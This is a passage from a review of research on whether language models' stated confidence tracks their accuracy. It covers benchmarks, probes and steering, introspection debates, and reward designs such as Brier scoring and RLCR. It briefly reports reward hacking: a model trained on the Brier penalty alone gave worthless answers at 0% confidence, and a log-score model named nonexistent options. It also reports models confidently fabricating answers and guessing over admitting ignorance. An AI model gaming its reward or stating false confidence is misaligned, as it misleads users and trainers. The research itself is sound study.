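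In their abstract, Mei and colleagues write that models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but their detailed results are milder. They compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini and averaged the two models' results. Overall, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much. Calibration got clearly worse only on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose a little but the calibration error rose much more, as the models became surer of wrong answers. This is plausible for questions about isolated facts, because further reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned, but it can make a guess look better supported.

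GPT-5's results on ConfidenceBench fit this pattern only loosely. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. Its accuracy also peaked at the standard setting, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Mei and colleagues also had a second model review the first one's reasoning. The second model, apparently the same model in a new session with no memory of the first, could change the confidence but not the answer. In their example, a model was 75% confident that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra in 1961; the correct year was 1969. The second model lowered the confidence to 20% because the reasoning relied on guesses from the two artists' biographies.

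When Mei and colleagues neutrally asked the reviewer to consider the uncertainty, the average calibration error rose slightly, but it fell when they told the reviewer to look for flaws, especially on SimpleQA. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, as people sometimes do when they go back over their own reasoning.

Even the improvement may not mean that the reviewer could spot wrong answers. Subtracting 20 points from the stated confidence in every answer would also reduce an overconfident model's calibration error, and would leave its AUROC unchanged. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors, which can't distinguish these two explanations.

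### Small open models

Small open models, with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), match their confidence to their accuracy much less well than the best frontier models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. It also cites a finding that stated confidence was an invalid signal in seven frontier models. That finding is hard to reconcile with ConfidenceBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 stated clearly higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so it may depend on the questions and prompts used.

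*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, in open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each, the five main models got between 16% and 29% right. Their average stated confidence was roughly 85% to 98%, which was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. A model that always claims to be nearly certain will have a gap of this size on any test where it is usually wrong, so the gap reflects the difficulty of MMLU-Pro as well as the models. On four easier sets, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse.

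On MMLU-Pro, the models' token probabilities were on average 25 to 60 points lower than their stated confidence for the same answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, token probability also matched accuracy much more closely, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085, compared with 0.625 for stated confidence.

Kim and Kang also found overconfidence in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average stated confidence was higher than accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and question set they used for this comparison. Neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better calibrated. Changing only the text before the answer, which alters the token probability, changed which of the two was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations.

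Grading can create much of the apparent overconfidence in these tests. When Kim and Kang accepted only answers that matched the key exactly, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average, even though the models' responses were unchanged. In a more extreme case, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering questions from ARC-Challenge, but kept grading software that read only the first character of each response. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14% because responses now began with words such as "Let" or "First". Grading the same responses by their final answers recovered nearly all of the loss. Comparing stated confidence with the 14% would have made the models look overconfident because of a software error.

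### How much depends on the way of asking

Mei and colleagues asked their reasoning models for confidence in four ways: a plain answer with a confidence, an answer with a confidence after step-by-step analysis, a confidence for every step, and five guesses with a confidence for each. The choice mattered much less than it had for earlier models that don't reason before answering. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that larger models' stated confidence changed less than smaller models' when researchers reworded the request, for example by changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–10.

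Karmakar and Chatterjee found that small open models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. For four of the five models, the size of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy changed by less than 0.10. But rewording the prompt could stop a model from giving a usable number. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B stated a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its responses about the sentiment of short texts. Averaging only the responses that contain a number can hide such failures.

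How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy may also depend on whose answer it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) presented the same multiple-choice answer either as the model's own or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. As the title indicates, models were overconfident in answers presented as their own.

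Kim and Kang gave their small models answers to rate without saying who had written them. On average, the models gave a correct answer 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer was rated higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. If ties count as half, the correct answer won 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This task is harder than the usual AUROC comparison, in which a model can do well just by being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

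The models' confidence depended more on an answer's wording than on whether it was correct. On trivia questions, they were 11.4 points more confident in the standard form of a correct answer (say, "United States") than in an accepted alternative ("USA"). When a model had got a question wrong, it was about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one, and 4.4 points more confident in it than in another model's wrong answer. The models weren't told who had written each answer, so whatever led a model to its wrong answer may also have made that answer look right.

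### Are models most confident when they make things up?

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) claims that "models report highest confidence precisely when they are fabricating", and gives an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence. At 0.28, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in about 72% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so a reader would do better to trust the answers the model is less sure about.

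Mason and Anand tested four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some questions were about facts, either ordinary (the capital of France) or surprising (the cube shape of wombat droppings). Others were about fabrications, either plausible (a syndrome with a made-up name) or obvious (treaties that never existed). The rest were unanswerable, such as what is in the next room. They report that the models' confidence was moderate on facts, lower on unanswerable questions and highest on plausible fabrications.

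The paper doesn't give the confidence scale, a result for each model or the number of responses behind the 0.28 to 0.36 range. Its main experiment put 200 questions to each model but tested two other signals, response length and the entropy of the token probabilities, which measures how widely they spread over the possible next tokens. Half of the questions had no correct answer and were designed to provoke fabrication.

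If the confidence test used a similar mix, the AUC mostly compares confidence on one type of question with confidence on another. The result might then mean that small models accept a false premise and describe an invented syndrome as confidently as a real one. That would be a serious fault, but it wouldn't mean that a model is more confident in "Sydney" than in "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital. On ordinary trivia, Kim and Kang's models of similar size were slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

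Mason and Anand didn't report stated confidence for any frontier model. The ConfidenceBench results are somewhat reassuring, since frontier models' stated confidence generally dropped to 25% on its unknowable questions. But the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day is obviously unknowable, whereas a made-up syndrome sounds like something a well-read person might have heard of.

Mason and Anand base their more general conclusion on a proof. They imagine someone asking what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. Under their definition of honesty, a model must almost always report the conclusion if the study exists and almost always decline to answer if it doesn't. A model given only the question will behave the same way in both cases, so it can't be honest in both. Calibration requires less, since a model that gets 60% of such questions right can state 60%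 confidence each time without knowing which studies exist.

The reported inversion also fits poorly with their view that text alone can't reliably separate true answers from fabrications. Reversing a signal with an AUC of 0.28 gives an AUC of 0.72, which would be better than response length, at 0.63, and not far below the 0.757 they report for entropy. Either the inversion is dependable and the text does carry useful information, or it depends on the mix of questions and is not a general fact about models.

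### Confidence in words

Models often express confidence to people in words such as "probably" or "I think" rather than in the numbers used in tests. Readers interpret these words very differently, but a model might still use each one consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each sentence a model wrote, they generated more answers to the same question and had a language model judge how many contradicted the sentence. If 3 out of 10 did, the sentence scored 0.7. The confidence level of "I think" for a model on a question set was the average score of all its sentences containing that phrase.

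These levels measure consistency, not accuracy, since a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a perfect score. They can show whether "probably" indicates how consistently a model gives an answer, but not how often the answer is right.

Among the frontier models, GPT-5 used its confidence words fairly steadily within one set of questions. A word's level in one part of a set predicted the scores in the rest with an average error of 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied the levels from one set to another, the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its words hardly differed in level, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. If the mean were 0.9, most words would lie within about 0.07 of it. When "possibly" and "almost certainly" go with nearly the same consistency, predicting the level of either is easy but not very useful. The order of Gemini's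 words also changed from set to set. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is always the same, was 0.32, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.

The open models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama-3.3-70B. Their errors were 0.10 to 0.16 within a set and 0.13 to 0.29 across sets, and most kept their words in roughly the same order. Much of that order came from the contrast between sentences with and without a hedge, so for many of the models tested, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model. It barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

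The meaning of a word such as "probably" also shifted with the difficulty of the questions. For most of the models, including GPT-5, answers given with the same word were more consistent on question sets where the model was more accurate. To interpret the word, a reader would need to know how hard the question is for the model, which is usually what they hoped to learn from the word.

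## Does stated confidence come from the process that produced the answer?

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy because it depends on something in the network that is also related to whether the particular answer is right. It can also match because the model has learned which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong and bases its confidence on the kind of question. Both processes may produce the same scores on a familiar test.

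The perfectly calibrated model in the earlier example stated 90% on half of its questions and 50% on the other half. If the 90% questions were all geography and the others all arithmetic, it could have done this by looking only at the topic. Someone who asked such a model only about geography would see 90% every time, which wouldn't help them find the one answer in ten that is wrong. If they moved on to the capitals of obscure provinces, where the model is right 40% of the time, it would still state 90%. Confidence that depended on the network's state as it produced each answer could fall on these questions, but only if that state is different when the model has little to go on. It might not be, because a familiar wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, may leave the network in much the same state as a right one.

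| Test | Confidence based only on the kind of question | Confidence based on the state behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that all look equally hard | Can't separate right from wrong answers | Can still separate them |
| New questions that look easy but aren't | Stays high | Can fall |
| Different answers to the same question | Same confidence | Can differ |
| Confidence before and after answering | Equally informative | More informative afterwards |

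Some cases fall in between. An unfamiliar name in a question may affect the network before it produces an answer. This effect depends on the model, since the name may have appeared often in another model's training data, but it doesn't indicate which answer the model will give.

### Confidence that exists before anyone asks for it

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led two studies of where stated confidence comes from inside the network. The main one, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mostly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals anyone can inspect. Gemma processes text through 62 layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never on later ones.

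The researchers used this restriction to test when the model computes its confidence. Their prompt contained a question, the answer the model had given in an earlier session, and a line break, followed by a request to rate the answer with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The activations at the line break can't depend on the request, because the request comes later. If those activations still help to determine the rating, the model computed something like confidence before it reached the request. The alternative is that it computes confidence at the last token of the prompt, just before it states the rating.

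To find out, they changed activations at one place at a time and watched the rating:

- They added the typical difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations, a technique called steering. At the line break this raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token it worked too, but only later in the network, around layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break it did nothing.
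- They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which pushed confidence to the lowest class, and then restored the original activations at a single token. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token brought back none.
- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, though the question and answer on the page stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question had no such effect, so the line break isn't simply storing the text of the answer.
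- They stopped some tokens from reading others. With a short prompt, preventing the last token from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from reading the line break changed about 21%. Preventing the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came earlier in the network.

Together these results suggest that information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break and then to the stated rating. This is clearly not the only route, since the restoration experiment recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and cutting the link between the last token and the line break had no effect with the original, longer prompt. The researchers think that with that prompt the information travels through the hundred or more tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering,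 replacing the line-break activations with an average also had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning carried the same information. The researchers call the stored signal the dominant source of stated confidence in their tests, but allow that there may be others.

Stated confidence seems to come from a second computation, which assesses how well the finished answer fits the question. In that sense, it is separate from the process that produced the answer. The network selects the answer's first word at the token just before the answer, but steering, restoring or averaging the activations there did not change the stated confidence. Token probabilities, summarised in six ways, explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

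Given the same preceding text, a network of this kind has the same activations whether it wrote the answer itself or somebody pasted it in. The signal at the line break is therefore computed from the text of the question and answer, and doesn't include a separate record of having written "Canberra". The network would compute something similar for an answer that came from elsewhere.

### Is the signal about the answer or the question?

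These interventions show that the stored signal affects the rating, but they don't show what the signal is based on. The model's activations at the line break can contain information from the question as well as the answer, so the signal could be an estimate of how hard the question looks. Copying an estimate of high difficulty into another question would also lower the rating.

In the follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct, yes or no. They also tried wrong answers from other sources. Gemma detected even the most plausible of these better than its own mistakes, and it detected less plausible ones better still. Its verdict must therefore depend on the answer, because a rule based only on the question would treat every answer to it alike. Kim and Kang's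 small models were likewise more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's.

When asked whether its answers were right, Gemma output "yes" for 98% of the correct ones but also for 68% of the wrong ones. It had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so out of 1,000 answers it would output "yes" for about 907, of which 740 are right. A "yes" would therefore be correct 82% of the time, a little more often than the answers themselves. A "no" is rare but more informative, as about 84% of the answers Gemma rejects are wrong.

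Among Gemma's wrong answers, the confidence it had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject, with an AUROC of 0.74, while token probability did no better than chance, at 0.48. One would expect this if a separate assessment drives both the confidence and the verdict. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model whose confidence came only from the signal that selected its answer could never conclude that the answer was wrong, because that signal is always strongest for the selected answer.

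A probe, which is a simple statistical model trained to predict something from activations, did better still. Using the line-break activations, it predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.96. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects only part of a richer internal signal. But the 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on an answer, and Gemma failed to reject two thirds of its wrong answers. When the probe had to predict whether a changed answer would be right, its AUROC was only 0.61. That is a weak signal, though stated confidence and token probabilities together did no better than chance.

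### An accuracy signal that the stated number leaves out

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report less favourable results. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their main analysis used versions that had not been trained to act as assistants. They had a model try each question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when they asked how likely it was to solve a problem but did not let it try.

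Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and its prediction rises as the activations move in that direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar take this to mean that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

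A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it may appear, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Two probes at right angles can also agree perfectly, for example if each reads a different one of two numbers in the activations that always rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar partly address this by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity, which they found to be about as far apart as random sets. That makes it less likely that the two signals share a part of the network, but they could still be correlated.

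They also report that the relationship reverses when one prompt asks for both a confidence and a solution. With a different way of finding the directions, the cosine was as high as 0.26 when they asked only for confidence, and as low as −0.63 when they asked for both. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem distorts the confidence signal. But their combined prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The result may still show that the instruction to solve the problem is enough to change how the model represents confidence.

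Miao and Ungar's steering experiments provide firmer evidence. Adding the confidence direction to Mistral-7B's activations on mathematics problems raised its average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. A direction derived from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia, strongly in Llama and Mistral and weakly in Qwen. They then used steering to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they took a target from the accuracy probe and steered just enough for the stated confidence to match it on average.

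| Model | Calibration error, unsteered (points) | Steered (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise the improvement as 4 to 7 times, which doesn't quite fit their figures. The steered confidence is an average over 50 statements per question, so a user who saw a single statement would get a noisier number.

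More importantly, the improvement comes from outside the model. The researchers trained a probe on the model's record of right and wrong answers, then pushed the output to agree with the probe. Printing the probe's prediction next to the answer would serve a reader about as well. It is also unclear what the probe picks up. Before the model starts writing its answer, the probe predicts how often the model gets that question right, which is a measure of how hard the question is for this model. The probe could rely on signs that any reader could see, such as whether a problem involves simple sums or olympiad geometry. If so, the claim that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong may mean only that the network represents what sort of problem it was given.

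### Do these findings conflict?

The two papers mostly address different questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines what determines the stated confidence once there is an answer to rate. Miao and Ungar measure how much information about accuracy the stated confidence leaves out when there is no answer yet. Stated confidence can depend causally on a stored assessment and still be a poor guide to accuracy, because the assessment is poor or because much of it is lost before the output. Kumaran and colleagues make the same point when they find more information in the activations than in the stated confidence.

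Results differ somewhat on how much information about correctness is lost between a model's activations and its stated confidence. Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence separated its right from its wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.71, so whatever produces that confidence must be related to accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, also on trivia, and found an AUROC of 0.55 for stated confidence but 0.84 for the best of six probes. The smaller model's activations contained far more information about correctness than its statements did, as Miao and Ungar would predict. Model size may explain part of the difference. Settling the question would require comparing the accuracy and confidence signals at the line break after a finished answer, in both small and large models.

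### How much does answering add?

If stated confidence depends on an assessment of the finished answer, it should be more reliable when given after the answer than before it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models to estimate the probability that they would get a question right, then to answer it, and then to estimate the probability that their answer was right. The questions covered facts, logic and mathematics.

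Confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but Kale describes the gains as "generally modest". They were largest in mathematics, where the model's working can reveal difficulties that the question didn't. On logic questions, the two closed models separated right answers from wrong ones better with the confidence they stated before answering, which had an AUROC of 0.73. Much of the information in a stated confidence is therefore already available from the question.

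In the open models, Kale also trained probes on the activations before and after the answer. They beat the stated confidence at both points, and the later probes were better calibrated than the earlier ones through most of the network. Kale then trained a predictor to reproduce the later probe's estimate from only the activations before the answer. It recovered much of the later probe's advantage in calibration, and it worked on other question sets in the same field. A system could therefore use it to decide whether to look something up before generating a full answer. The result also suggests that much of the later probe's estimate wasn't about the particular answer. If the estimate had depended mainly on whether the model wrote "Canberra" or "Sydney", the predictor could have reproduced it only if the earlier activations already indicated which one the model would write.

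*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, tested both abilities in older models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, without asking the models to describe themselves. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team tries to get as many right as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to its teammate. The researchers compared the model's choices with its results when it had to answer every question itself. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, 8 of 11 models raised their accuracy by more than chance. On short factual questions only two did, partly because some models delegated far too much or too little.

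A fairer measure is the correlation between a model's choosing to answer a question and its having answered that question correctly before, because this doesn't penalize a model for setting its threshold badly. The highest correlation was 0.32. Even that may overstate the models' access to their own state, because they could use visible cues such as the length of the question. When several such cues were controlled for, earlier correctness still predicted the choice on all four question sets for five models, including Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, though other cues may have been missed. Models also relied on signs of difficulty that were unrelated to what they themselves got right, as they would if they were estimating what a typical test-taker finds hard.

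Their Second Chance Game tests whether models can predict their own answers. A model sees a multiple-choice question again, without its earlier answer, and is told that this answer was wrong. If it can work out what it would have said, it should pick something else. Models change some answers simply because the prompt is different, so a control prompt told them instead that the earlier answer had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best a quarter as often as they should have. GPT-4.1 gave the strongest evidence. When it changed its answer on the factual questions, it moved to its earlier second choice 71% of the time, which suggests that it was ruling out its first choice rather than guessing. On the whole, though, these models were better at judging whether they could answer than at predicting the answer.

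### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

A self-description can be correct without arising from the process it describes. Because most people prefer quiet washing machines, a model might report the same preference and happen to be right about its own choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report faithful if it is accurate and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both.

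To study the difference, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other features. His choices followed hidden weights that the researchers had drawn at random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. In a separate session, they asked the model to report how much weight it gave each feature, which they had never trained it to do.

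Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The earlier and later versions of the model therefore chose about equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they described their choices.

They then taught both versions new characters and estimated which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. If the same parts matter for both, the report plausibly has the same cause as the behaviour. Over 32 pairs, the overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means complete overlap. In the accurate reporters, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied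 most on layer 49, which may be too late in the network for the reporting mechanism to use. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also helped the other task much more in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't certify any individual model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one whose reports are true for unrelated reasons. Their experiment concerned preferences that they had installed, so its results may not carry over to confidence. But it offers a way to test for a shared cause without having to understand the report.

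Other self-reports look much less grounded in a model's internal states than Gemma's stated confidence does. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight open models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were during a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes for the same four states. Asking for a rating shifted the probe readings a great deal, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, probe readings from before the question explained 2% of the variation in the ratings, and readings from after it explained 14%. Each rating also tended to track the probes for the other three states as closely as the probe for its own. Asking about a state therefore seems to change it. Gemma's confidence signal at least partly avoids this problem because it is stored before the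 model is asked about its confidence. This difference is a reason to test each kind of self-report separately.

### Is any of this introspection?

One objection is that introspection requires privileged access, a way of finding out about oneself that others don't have. Suppose a model reads its own erratic text and concludes that its temperature setting must be high. The temperature caused the text and the text caused the conclusion, so there is a causal link from the state to the report. Yet anyone who read the text could have concluded the same. Atkinson and colleagues recount a dispute over this kind of case. Song and colleagues argued in 2025, against Comsa and Shanahan, that a causal link isn't enough for introspection. Song and colleagues had also found that models' apparent special insight into their own judgements about language came largely from the similarity between models. A sufficiently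 similar model could predict those judgements about as well. However, models trained to predict their own behaviour have done better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which is some evidence of privileged access.

Another objection is that the stored signal may be about the world rather than the model. If the network checks whether "Canberra" fits the question, it is assessing a claim about Australia, much as a person using the transparency method does. It could assess a stranger's answer in the same way, so the check looks more like evaluating an answer than introspection, even when the answer is the model's own. Keeling and Street regard it as an open question whether models have credences. If models have none, there may be no inner degree of belief for introspection to find. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* leaves open whether the process it describes is introspection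 in any strong sense.

A model's stated confidence can help a reader decide whether to rely on an answer even if it doesn't come from introspection. A fuel gauge is reliable because the level in the tank moves the needle, so the needle would be in a different position if the tank were empty. Likewise, a stated confidence is useful if it would have been lower had the answer been wrong. Some independence from the process that produced the answer is an advantage for this purpose, because a check that shares all of the process's faults can't reveal any of them.

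If a model assesses its own answer just as it would a stranger's, the assessment can still support the claim "my answer is right", or a percentage that the reader uses as a forecast, because both concern the answer. It is a poor guide to whether "I am 90% sure" is true as a literal report of the model's credence, or whether "I was already certain when I answered" is true, because those statements are about the model's state.

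The reply also depends on the right kind of causal link. In the example of geography and arithmetic, the topic causes both the model's mistakes and its stated confidence, which makes the confidence reliable as long as the questions stay the same. The privileged-access objection suggests a practical test for such cases, useful even to someone who doesn't care what counts as introspection. The test is to train an outside predictor that is given only the question and the model's past results. If it forecasts the model's mistakes as well as the model's own confidence does, the reader learns nothing from the confidence that the predictor couldn't provide.

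## Can training make stated confidence as trustworthy as the answers?

Training can improve stated confidence only if the training score depends on it. Much of the training that makes models better at answering does not score stated confidence.

### What a reward for right answers leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. For questions with a known answer, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and also states its confidence, "Canberra, 100%" and "Canberra, 3%" both score 1, while "Sydney" scores 0 with either number. Because the score doesn't depend on the stated confidence, training changes that confidence only as a side effect, if at all.

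The same score favours guessing over admitting ignorance. A guess with a chance *q* of being right has an expected score of *q*, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing is therefore the better policy however small *q* is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

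Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used tests score "I don't know". Nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, may give it some credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing invented details. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on most of these tests than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. This scoring encourages guessing, but the finding doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models results from it.

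Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If a correct answer earns one point, an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). A model that follows this rule shows only whether *q* is above *t*. Training it to state *q* itself requires a score that depends on the stated probability.

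### Why the honest number gives the best Brier score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that if an answer has a chance *q* of being right, stating a confidence *c* equal to *q* minimizes the expected penalty. To prove this, let the outcome *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The Brier penalty is (*c* − *y*)². With probability *q* the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − *c*)². Otherwise it is *c*². The expected penalty is

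$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = c^2 - 2qc + q = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term *q*(1 − *q*) doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The term (*c* − *q*)² is zero when *c* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its expected penalty only by honestly stating *q*. Stating a confidence 30 percentage points too high or too low adds 0.09 to the expected penalty.

Other natural penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *c* and *y*, its expected value would be *q* + *c*(1 − 2*q*). When *q* is above one half, this falls as *c* rises, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would minimize its expected penalty by stating 100%.

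For a trained network, *q* is the share of right answers among the cases it can't tell apart. If nothing in the network distinguishes the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, it can do no better than state its overall accuracy every time. A proper score rewards a model for using whatever information it has, but doesn't give it new information.

### Rewarding the answer and the number together

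Training on the Brier penalty alone would be a mistake. If a model's stated confidence equals its probability *q* of being right, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*), which is zero whether the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect.

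Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

The expected value of *y* is *q*, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - (c-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

For any answer, this is highest at *c* = *q*, where it equals *q*². Since *q*² rises with *q*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09 if it states 30%. A deliberate error stated with 0% confidence earns nothing. Always stating 100% confidence earns 2*q* − 1 on average, which is negative whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. This reward still never favours silence over a guess, but it does favour stating low confidence in a poor guess.

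Not every proper score can replace the Brier penalty here. The logarithmic penalty at stated confidence *c* is −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so it has no upper limit. With one point for correctness, an answer with accurately stated confidence and less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which models saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always named an option that didn't exist, with 0% confidence. The one trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't learn to give deliberately wrong answers and was only slightly worse than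 the Brier version, so the risk depends on how often the model is unsure.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to give the model reason to be uncertain. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it had not trained on, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

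| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to rate the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

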